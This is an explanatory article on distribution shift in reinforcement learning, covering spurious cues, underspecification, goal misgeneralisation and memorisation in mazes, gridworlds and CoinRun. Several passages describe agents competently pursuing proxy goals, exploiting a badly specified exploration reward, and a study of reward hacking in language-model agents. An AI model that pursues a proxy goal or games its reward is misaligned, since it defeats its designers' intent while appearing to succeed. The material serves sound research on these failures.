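# Distribution shift in reinforcement learning: agents that learn spurious cues from their training environments

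## What distribution shift means for a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the agent trained in and those it encounters in deployment. It matters because reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that occur in training. If the exit of every training maze is in the same corner, an agent that heads for exits earns the same reward as one that heads for that corner, and their behaviour differs only when somebody moves the exit. The corner is then a spurious cue, meaning that it is correlated with reward in training but is not what the reward is for. Much of the evidence on spurious cues in reinforcement learning comes from mazes and simple video games, where an experimenter can move the exit without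 changing anything else.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which in a maze consists of the positions of the walls, the exit and the agent. The agent receives an observation of that state, often an image, and selects an action, such as moving up, down, left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run through the maze, which ends when the agent reaches the exit or a step limit.

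The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training searches for a policy with a high average return. Many experiments also discount rewards, multiplying each later one by a further factor slightly below 1 so that earlier rewards count for more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave their maze agents +1 for the move that reached the goal and −0.1 for every other move, with a limit of 200 moves. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal on its eighth move has a return of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and one that never reaches it has a return of −20.

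Many agents consist of an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the training algorithm in most maze experiments, runs a batch of episodes and then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the critic's estimate. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. The network is usually convolutional. It passes small learned filters across the image, so it responds to a pattern, such as the outline of an exit, wherever it appears. Its later layers can still learn where in the image things tend to be.

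### Levels and distributions over levels

A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as one maze layout with its start and exit. Researchers usually create levels by procedural generation, in which a program turns a random seed into a level. The program's settings determine the distribution over levels, meaning how probable each layout and exit position is. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses Procgen, a suite of small video games from OpenAI, as its standard example. Researchers using Procgen usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full distribution.

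The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen levels. An agent that averages 0.95 on its training levels and 0.60 on new ones has a gap of 0.35, a sign that it has partly memorised the 200 levels. Kirk and colleagues warn against reading the gap without the returns, since an agent that moves at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero.

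The Procgen test uses new levels from the training distribution. A test under distribution shift changes the distribution itself, and the same agent can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a generator varies the walls at random but always puts the exit in the top right corner. An agent that ignores the exit and walks to that corner would pass every new level from this generator. Its error would show up only in levels from a generator that puts the exit elsewhere.

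### What can shift

The word "shift" covers quite different changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits a single step of interaction into the parts that generate it and defines a shift as a change in at least one of them.

| Part that changes | What it governs | Example in a maze |
|---|---|---|
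| Initial state | What the level looks like at the start | The exit, always top right in training, now lies elsewhere |
| Transition dynamics | What an action leads to | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Reward mechanism | What pays, and how much | The target pays 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 |
| Observation mechanism | How the state appears to the agent | The agent's view slips by one cell in both directions |

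The last three examples come from the 30 by 30 grid that Wibowo and colleagues used for their own tests. They also list a fifth part, policy implementation, which is the machinery that carries out the policy, such as a computer that rounds the network's output scores before picking an action. Kirk and colleagues had earlier used the four parts in the table to sort 55 environments. State variation was the most common, appearing in 42 of them, while reward varied in 20, always alongside another part. State variation is more common partly because rearranging the objects in a maze takes less work than rebuilding its physics or its reward.

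In this taxonomy, moving the exit changes the initial state, because the generator sets the exit's position before the first move. The reward now comes from a different cell, but the rule is the same: the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift in causal terms, as an intervention that replaces the distribution of some variables and leaves the rest of the causal structure in place. In the maze, the intervention breaks the link between exit and corner but keeps the link between exit and reward.

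Robustness to one of these changes is poor evidence of robustness to another, so a claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" needs to name the shift. In the 30 by 30 grid, Wibowo and colleagues introduced each shift after 250 of 400 episodes and let the agents keep learning. When the obstacles began to move, agents that used DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, returned close to their earlier success rate. The same change harmed PPO agents more than any other shift did. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because each condition had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

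### A 5 by 5 maze in numbers

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner. The example here uses a smaller maze, with an exit instead of cheese, to simplify the arithmetic. The maze has 25 cells, all of them reachable, and its walls vary from level to level. The exit is in the top right corner in 99% of the training levels and in one of the other 24 cells in the remaining 1%. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the episode on the exit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

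Suppose two policies can each find their way through any maze without error. One walks to the exit and stops, while the other walks to the top right cell and stops, whatever is there. In training, the exit policy has an average return of 1. The corner policy succeeds in 99 levels out of 100, so its average return is 0.99. If the exit is then equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells, the corner policy succeeds only when the exit is in the top right cell, and its average return falls to 1/25 = 0.04.

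| Where the exit is | "Go to the exit" | "Go to the corner" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right in 99% of levels | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Top right in 100% of levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equally likely in any cell | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Here, reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. In this maze, the difference in return between the two goals equals the share of distinguishing levels, which is 1% in training and 96% afterwards.

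A difference of 0.01 in return is a weaker training signal than it looks, because a training algorithm estimates returns from samples. A batch of 100 levels has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing no distinguishing level, in which case the two policies score the same. Real policies also make mistakes, which can reverse the difference. Suppose the policy that looks for the exit gets lost in 3% of levels, while the simpler policy of walking to the corner always gets there. Their returns are then 0.97 and 0.99, so the corner policy earns more reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy goal can still be approximately optimal in training if distinguishing levels are rare enough.

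Longer training could in principle make up the last hundredth, but when the share is 100% there is nothing left to make up. The two policies reach the same cell in every training level and collect the same reward, so neither more training nor more levels from the same generator gives any reason to prefer one to the other. The generalisation gap doesn't distinguish them either, because the corner policy scores exactly the same on fresh levels from the training generator, which makes its gap zero.

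The example assumes that crossing the exit does not count as reaching it, which makes the test look more informative than it otherwise would. If crossing counted, the corner policy would often succeed by accident. Starting from the bottom left, it crosses at least nine of the 25 cells, counting the first and the last, so it would score at least 9/25 = 0.36 with the exit placed at random. A moderate score after a shift therefore does not by itself show that the agent was looking for the exit.

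### Why training yields one policy and not another

The 100% row is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different solutions that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those solutions can behave very differently in deployment, even when the training runs differed only in their random seed. Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which whatever scores best in training has to do worse later. The maze contains no such conflict, since "go to the exit" is the best policy both before and after the shift, but an agent can do equally well in training without learning that policy.

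A range of policies between the intended policy and the pure corner policy also have a perfect return when the exit is always top right. One such policy goes to the exit whenever the exit is in the top row, and to the corner otherwise. With the exit in a random cell, it would score 5/25 = 0.20.

Something other than reward must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, name two factors: chance, such as the network's random starting values, and inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others when the data allow both. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect proxy goals to be easier to learn as a rule, because they can rest on simpler features or on features the network favours, and because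 some of them can be achieved more often on the way to the intended goal. The corner is plausibly the simpler goal because it is in the same place in every image, whereas a policy that goes to the exit has to detect a small object and find a route to it.

That argument concerns only what is likely, and inductive bias has to be measured. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then placed them in mazes with two objects. Nothing in training had settled which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should approach, but similarity in shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than similarity in colour. Reward could not have produced that preference, because shape and colour had always identified the same object during training.

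### Capability failure and goal misgeneralisation

A policy that scores badly after a shift may show a capability failure, where it no longer does anything competent, or goal misgeneralisation, where it still acts competently but towards something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with a policy that has learned to solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. If the policy has memorised one route and an experimenter moves the start, it may get stuck or wander at random, which is a capability failure. If the experimenter moves the goal and the policy still walks reliably to the old location, that is goal misgeneralisation.

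Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it had learned to do by following a partner program that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included them. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the competent agent did worse than a broken one would have. This is the main reason to distinguish the two failures.

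"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the agent to have an inner representation of a goal, or any desire. Their definition is stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues, who require only that the policy earn little reward while acting in a goal-directed way, for which they give a formal test. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task after a little more tuning. If an agent walks to the old corner because its network cannot detect an exit anywhere else, it has misgeneralised its goal under the looser definition, but under the stricter one it may only have a capability failure.

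A capability failure or goal misgeneralisation produces a low score under a correct reward, whereas a badly specified reward can give a high score to behaviour the designer did not want. Suppose the designer of the 5 by 5 maze encourages exploration by giving 0.1 for every newly visited cell as well as 1 for the exit. A direct walk of eight moves from the bottom left to the top right then returns 1.8, and a tour of the whole maze that ends at the exit returns 3.4. The agent that tours the maze scores high because it does what the reward encourages. Correct feedback in training does not rule out the other two failures. Friedl and colleagues, who study systems trained to answer questions honestly, prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when the feedback contains no errors.

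A miswritten reward can produce the same behavior as a spurious cue, but it needs a different remedy. If a designer noticed that the exit was always top right and wrote the reward as "1 for reaching the top right cell", the agent would walk to the corner just as before. Adding training levels with the exit elsewhere gives an agent with the correct reward a reason to look for the exit, but it changes nothing under the miswritten reward, because the agent is still rewarded for reaching the corner. Adding levels therefore works only if the reward is correct in the levels that used to be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward in their own work, but concede that in practice a reward function may well be wrong in those levels.

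## Agents trained in one maze with a fixed goal

An agent that always trains in the same maze with the goal in the same place can learn one set of directions instead of learning to navigate. Many early studies tested agents in the same mazes used for training, so they could not distinguish between the two.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used mazes in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game environment. The agent saw only an 84 by 84 pixel image of what was in front of it. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit along the way. Each time it reached the goal, it reappeared at a random place in the same maze and had to find the goal again, until the episode ended. The goal never moved in the fixed-goal mazes, while in the random-goal mazes it moved only at the start of each episode. In both kinds of maze,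 the walls were the same in training and testing.

The table gives the agents' scores as a percentage of a professional game player's. A recurrent network carries some of its internal state over from step to step, which gives the agent a memory. The agent in the last column has two recurrent layers and was also trained to predict how far away things in the image are.

| Maze | No memory | Recurrent memory | Two-layer memory and depth prediction |
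|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 83% | 103% | 125% |
| Large, fixed goal | 47% | 91% | 116% |
| Small, random goal | 58% | 61% | 91% |
| Large, random goal | 40% | 33% | 59% |

Each figure averages the best five of 64 training runs, so the results somewhat overstate the agents' typical performance. With a fixed goal, the strongest agent beat the professional in both mazes. With a random goal, it did worse than the professional, by a wide margin in the large maze. There it took an average of 15.4 seconds to find the goal for the first time and 15.0 seconds for each later visit, so having found the goal once was almost no help. In the small random-goal maze, the times were 14.0 and 7.1 seconds. Mirowski and colleagues expected procedurally generated mazes to be harder for their agents because the recurrent memory had limited capacity.

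### Changing the start, the goal and the map

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tested that expectation with a simplified version of the same agent. They generated 1,100 mazes, 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. They made the task harder in five stages, randomising first the agent's starting point, then the goal and finally the map. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps, and as before, the agent reappeared in the maze each time it reached the goal.

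Total reward cannot distinguish an agent that searches quickly from one that remembers where the goal is, so Dhiman and colleagues used two other measures. Latency-1:>1, which they took from Mirowski and colleagues, is the time the agent takes to first find the goal divided by the average time it takes to reach it again. If the agent reaches the goal n times, first at step t₁ and last at step tₙ, the measure equals (n − 1) × t₁ / (tₙ − t₁). Distance-inefficiency, which they added, is the distance the agent covers on its return trips divided by the approximate shortest distance for those trips. It leaves out the first search because the agent cannot know the shortest path to a goal it has not yet found.

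Suppose an agent reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 520 and 600. The first search took 300 steps and the three return trips averaged 100, so Latency-1:>1 is 300/100 = 3. If the return trips covered 12, 14 and 10 blocks of the maze, and the shortest paths were 9, 12 and 9 blocks, Distance-inefficiency is 36/30 = 1.2. The table compares this agent with two other hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Reaches the goal at steps | Latency-1:>1 | Distance-inefficiency |
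|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, then returns | 300, 400, 520, 600 | 3 | 36/30 = 1.2 |
| Learned the goal's position in training | 90, 180, 270, 360 | 1 | 30/30 = 1.0 |
| Searches afresh every time | 280, 600, 850, 1,120 | 1 | 105/30 = 3.5 |

An agent can therefore have a Latency-1:>1 of 1 either because it had already learned the goal's position before the episode or because it still hasn't learned it after several visits. For this reason, Dhiman and colleagues treat the measure as meaningful only where the agent cannot have learned the goal's position in advance.

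Their results, from ten mazes with 100 episodes each, were as follows.

| Stage | Start | Goal | Map | Latency-1:>1 | Distance-inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Not informative | About 1 |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | Not informative | About 1 |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | About 1 | Large |

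With a fixed goal, the agent took close to the shortest path, even from random starting points. With a random goal in a familiar maze, it usually returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, but by a roundabout route. In the fifth stage, it returned no faster.

The ten mazes in that fifth stage were among the 1,000 the agent had trained on, so unfamiliar walls cannot fully explain the result. On the 100 unseen mazes, the agent again showed no measurable sign of using what it had just explored. Its average reward on the unseen mazes rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further with 500 or 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a general way of searching, and that 100 mazes were already varied enough to teach it.

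The researchers also placed the agents trained on 1,000 mazes in a simple square circuit, where one way round to the goal is shorter than the other. The agents took the shorter way 50.4% of the time and tended to set off in the direction they were already facing. On a second simple map, where the choice did not depend on the initial direction, they took the shorter way 42.6% of the time, but the spread was 35.1 percentage points, so that figure is weak evidence by itself. The study tested only one architecture with one training algorithm, so it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

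### How the route gets into the weights

In a fixed maze with a fixed goal, the best action at any given spot is the same in every episode. Training can therefore tie each view directly to an action, such as turning left at a particular corner. The agent can then take nearly the shortest path from any starting point without planning or representing the goal, so short paths from random starting points, as in the second stage, are not evidence of planning.

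The agent without memory is the best evidence that this can happen. It cannot record anything during an episode, so any information it has about the maze must be in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It still reached 83% of the professional's score in the small fixed-goal maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it had learned either such a reactive policy or a wall-following strategy. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the agent's location from its network's activity. For the memoryless agent in that maze, the classifier picked the correct one of 50 locations 64.3% of the time. This favours the first explanation, because an agent can follow a wall without distinguishing it from other walls.

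When the goal moves between episodes, the weights can still store the layout of the walls, but the agent has to record the goal's position during the episode. When the map changes too, the agent has to record the walls as well. Across the five stages, performance gets worse as the agent has to record more during the episode.

Training in a fixed maze with a fixed goal is therefore another case of underspecification. But neither study moved the goal after training an agent with a fixed one, so neither shows whether the agent would have walked to the old location or gotten lost.

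### One layout and a lake of lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tiny grid environments built at DeepMind to illustrate safety problems. In one of them, the agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The agent trains on a single layout and is tested on layouts where the bridge across the lava is one cell higher or lower.

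Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. In the test layouts, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Walking directly to the goal would have earned 50 minus the number of steps. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, losing 100 points. This is mostly a capability failure, in the sense defined earlier.

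Each observation contained the entire grid, including the lava, so poor visibility does not explain the agents' behaviour. But in training the lava was always in the same cells, so checking for it earned no extra reward. Both networks were also plain multi-layer perceptrons, which have separate weights for each cell of the grid. The networks therefore never learned to handle lava in a new cell, which may be why the agents behaved erratically instead of simply repeating the old route.

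DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* explains that the shortest training path runs right beside the lava, and the shift puts lava across it. Leike and colleagues describe two policies that would cope. One watches for the lava and steers around it, and the other keeps as far from it as possible from the start. The reward made the problem slightly worse by deducting 1 point per step, which discourages the detour that the second policy might involve. Leike and colleagues deliberately left out additional training layouts, because with many variants the test layout would no longer have required strong generalisation.

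An agent can also fail here without having memorised a route. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on a text version of this gridworld that they had not been trained on. All four had negative average returns, from −6.5 to −54.7. In one episode, GPT-5-mini misjudged its position relative to the gap and moved up into the lava. Reinforcement learning on the environment then raised the scores of smaller models, which shows that they could learn the task but not how well training on one layout would transfer to another.

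### Agents with a spatial memory or a map

In *Neural Map*, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017) had already obtained much better results on unseen mazes with an agent of a different design. The agent's memory is a grid with one cell for each part of the maze. At each step, the network can write only to the cell for the agent's current position, so a record of one corridor stays intact while the agent explores another. An ordinary recurrent network updates its whole memory at every step and can easily overwrite what it stored earlier.

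The main test of Neural Map agents used two-dimensional mazes with two coloured goals. A tile near the start indicated which goal was correct, and the agent saw only a small area ahead of it. The best Neural Map agent solved 96.4% of 1,000 unseen mazes. An agent with an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent memory, solved 57.4%, and random moves solved 38.8%. In the largest mazes, which were 13 to 15 cells across and no larger than those in training, the Neural Map agent solved 94.0% and the LSTM agent 47.5%.

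Dhiman and colleagues object that this is not the ability they were testing. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, so it never has to find its way back. It has to remember the colour of a tile, and perhaps which corridors it has already tried, but not the route to the goal. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two memories, because both agents faced the same task.

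Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave the agent a map that marked the target but not the agent's position. One part of the agent's network turned the first-person view into a small local map, and another compared this with the full map to estimate where the agent was. A conventional shortest-path algorithm then computed the direction to go, and a learned policy followed it.

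Brunner and colleagues trained the agent on just 100 mazes, up to 13 by 13 cells, and tested it on 900 new ones. It found the target in 99% of the 13 by 13 mazes and in 91% of the 21 by 21 mazes, which have about three times as much space to move in. The agent did generalise to larger mazes, but with a good deal of help. It had a compass and received its true position during training. Its route planner was built in, so it mainly learned to work out where it was.

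### Architecture, inputs and training data

These results suggest that a shortage of training mazes is not the only cause of the failure on unseen mazes. The LSTM and Neural Map agents both trained on a practically endless supply of random mazes, yet the Neural Map agent solved 39 percentage points more of the test mazes. Some of that advantage may come from an input rather than the memory, since the Neural Map requires the agent's exact position. Dhiman and colleagues' agent received only the image, its previous action and its previous reward.

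Training data also mattered for agents with a spatial memory. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov ran a second experiment in the video game Doom, where they trained agents in a single maze with random goal positions. With an LSTM alone, success fell from 69.2% in the training maze to 52.4% in six unseen ones. Adding a Neural Map, a form of spatial memory, reduced the drop from 16.8 to 11.7 percentage points, with success falling from 78.3% to 66.6%.

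Training on varied mazes removes the reward for memorising one route. Later experiments measured how many training levels this requires in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Varied mazes do not by themselves give the agent a good way to record a new maze while exploring it, but a spatial memory or a map helps with this.

### More recent tests

An ordinary recurrent memory can be enough under the right conditions. *RL²*, a 2016 paper on recurrent agents, reported shorter second visits in random mazes, though the agents made imperfect use of what they had learned. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) reported a much stronger result in mazes of 10 by 10 cells. The agent saw only the 3 by 3 area around it. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact, as in the experiments of Dhiman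 and colleagues, and its score depended on the length of its last successful trip.

Li and Liu trained the agent by an evolutionary method. Each round generated 200 new mazes, tested 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network on them, shifted the network towards the copies that did best, and discarded the mazes. About 8,000 rounds, or some 1.6 million mazes, were enough. On 10,000 unseen layouts, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last trip was close to the shortest path. The network's memory mattered, since disturbing the parts of it most closely related to the agent's path doubled the path length and halved the success rate.

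So the failure that Dhiman and colleagues found was not a general limit of recurrent networks. What made the difference is less clear, because Li and Liu changed several things at once. They used far more mazes and a score that directly rewarded a short final trip, but they also replaced the 3D world seen through a camera with a flat grid and four possible moves.

Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Where You Walk*, returned to a more realistic setting, a simulated four-legged robot that had to control its own joints while exploring. They trained versions of the robot with several kinds of memory on 300,000 mazes and tested each on 100 unseen mazes. The robot had no goal to find, and had 70 seconds to visit as many of a maze's 25 cells as possible. Coverage was broadly comparable across the memory designs, including a spatial memory similar to the Neural Map, and ranged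 from 65% to 83%.

Magnus and colleagues also checked how well the walls of the maze could be reconstructed from each agent's internal state. The error fell from 0.33 to 0.1 as the robot with the spatial memory explored, but stayed more than three times as high with every other design. Robots with those other designs sometimes kept circling the same walls. Coverage alone would not have revealed this difference, just as a score in a fixed maze does not reveal whether the agent can navigate. The comparison is unfair to the Transformer, which could use only its ten most recent observations because of a limit on computer memory. The LSTM had no such limit but also failed to retain the layout, even though all the agents received an estimate of their position and extra training in predicting the walls.

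## CoinRun and random mazes: how many training levels prevent memorising

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained an agent on a video game and reported its score on the same game. Their main worry was that a program could score well by replaying a fixed list of button presses. One such algorithm, Brute, had at one point beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed a safeguard called sticky actions, in which the game has a fixed probability at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A fixed list soon fails under this rule.

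Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that sticky actions do not expose a neural network that has memorised its training levels. Agents trained on as few as 10 small mazes did badly in new mazes, but still scored well in the old ones when a quarter of their actions were sticky. The agents react to what is on the screen, so after an unwanted move they carry on from wherever they end up. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended testing agents on levels not used in training, even in games with built-in randomness.

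A 2018 benchmark divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but a commercial game has a limited number of levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this limit by using games that generate their levels procedurally.

### Two games with unlimited levels

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are chasms, stationary saws and enemies that pace back and forth, all of which are deadly. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A good agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character. For each level, the generator picks one of three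 difficulty settings, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how many obstacles they contain.

RandomMazes looks simpler but requires memory. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 area of cells around it. It has 500 steps to reach the goal, which gives a fixed reward. The agent has an LSTM, so it can in principle remember which corridors it has tried.

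### The generalisation curves

For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues made eight training sets, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000 levels. In a ninth condition, agents played a new level in every episode. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, generating new training sets each time, then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator without further training.

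The unbounded condition used about 2 million levels. If episodes were about as long in the other conditions, an agent with 100 training levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times.

The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first on the training levels and then on unseen ones. The small network has three convolutional layers. The larger one, IMPALA-CNN, is a deeper convolutional network. The RandomMazes agents also used IMPALA-CNN, and their figures come from three seeds.

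| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 32,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 93.1 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 97.7 |
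| Unbounded | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting in CoinRun as substantial below 4,000 levels. This is not a sharp threshold, since at 4,000 levels the gap between training and test performance was still 12 percentage points for the small network but less than 2 for the larger one. RandomMazes needed far more levels. The gap was still sizeable at 20,000 and fell below 1 point only at 64,000. They suspect that the need for memory makes generalising harder, and that an LSTM may be poorly suited to it.

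Dhiman and colleagues trained their navigation agents on at most 1,000 mazes. A RandomMazes agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones. The two environments are too different for a direct comparison, but 1,000 mazes may be too few to prevent memorising.

The lowest scores in the table, such as 67% of levels solved, are also worse than they look, because an agent that sees nothing can collect the coin in about half the levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a slightly later version of CoinRun with its observations masked, and it still scored about 5 out of 10.

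Cobbe and colleagues also introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that as many as 10,000 were needed to close the gap between training and test scores. RandomMazes requires even more, but Procgen's own maze game does not, possibly because it shows the whole maze by default. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size. An agent that memorises levels should do worse when there are more of them, so Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to a natural curriculum, in which the easy levels in a large set teach skills that help with the difficult ones.

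In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, where completing one level led to the next, as in an ordinary video game. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### How an agent memorises a level

An agent can get a high training score by memorising levels or by learning a general rule, so the score alone does not show which it did. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues isolated memorisation by making the rule useless in some training sets. Their mazes contained objects to collect and objects to avoid, and the best possible score was 2.1. In those training sets, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of 50%. Each level kept the same flips every time the agent played it, so the agent could memorise them, but an object's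 appearance no longer indicated whether to collect it.

The table shows the average scores of the three best agents with a convolutional network, first in training and then on unseen levels with normal rewards.

| Training levels | Normal rewards | Randomly flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

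The network could memorise arbitrary rewards in 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. When the rewards followed a rule, the same network learned the rule from the same number of mazes. An agent with enough capacity to memorise therefore does not necessarily do so. A larger convolutional network memorised more of the 10,000 random mazes, scoring 1.6 instead of 1.2, and still scored 2.1 on unseen normal ones.

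Inductive bias seems to affect generalisation. A multi-layer perceptron trained on 1,000 normal mazes scored 1.6 on unseen ones, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional network. The convolutional design suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it is.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on simulated control tasks, such as throwing a ball into a box. They divided the possible states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some or all of them by random numbers between −1 and 1 that depended on the starting situation. Agents trained on one starting situation learned the random rewards, but those trained on 100 could not memorise them all and mostly learned the true reward, provided some of it remained. Under normal rewards, five starting situations were enough for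 the throwing task. When the researchers put out five boxes and told the agent which one counted, even 100 were too few. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends heavily on the task.

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a memorising agent in CoinRun can identify a level from its background or from a peculiarity of its layout, such as two enemies before the first platform. It can then play that level like a speedrunner, who knows every hazard in advance. For example, it can take a running jump without seeing where it will land, because the landing place in that level is always safe. If the agent identified the level by its background, the background is acting as a spurious cue.

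Bertran and colleagues prove that when an agent cannot see everything relevant, the best policy for a finite set of levels may use knowledge specific to those levels and so differ from the best general policy. The effect appeared in their CoinRun experiments, where an agent trained on 500 levels averaged a return of 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited number of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on the new ones. It was also more cautious, taking an average of 4.65 more steps on the 500 levels, where episodes lasted roughly 45 to 50 steps, although this difference varied widely between levels.

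Unlike the 5 by 5 maze, CoinRun with 500 levels therefore does contain a structural conflict: an agent that plays in the general way gives up some training reward. Bertran and colleagues also bound the expected difference between a policy's value on n training levels and its value on the game as a whole:

difference ≤ √(2C² × MI / n)

C is a constant set by the range of possible returns. MI is the mutual information, which measures how much the policy depends on which levels were in the training set. Quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound if MI stays the same. Reducing the information the policy carries about individual levels also lowers the bound.

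### Regularisation, larger networks and randomness

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from fitting the details of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues tested several of them in CoinRun, on agents with the larger network and 500 training levels.

| Technique | What it does in training | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large weights | Noticeably smaller gap |
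| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network | Smaller gap, but less so than with L2 |
| Data augmentation | Covers random rectangles of the image with random colours | Better scores on unseen levels |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the signals between layers | Significantly better scores on unseen levels |
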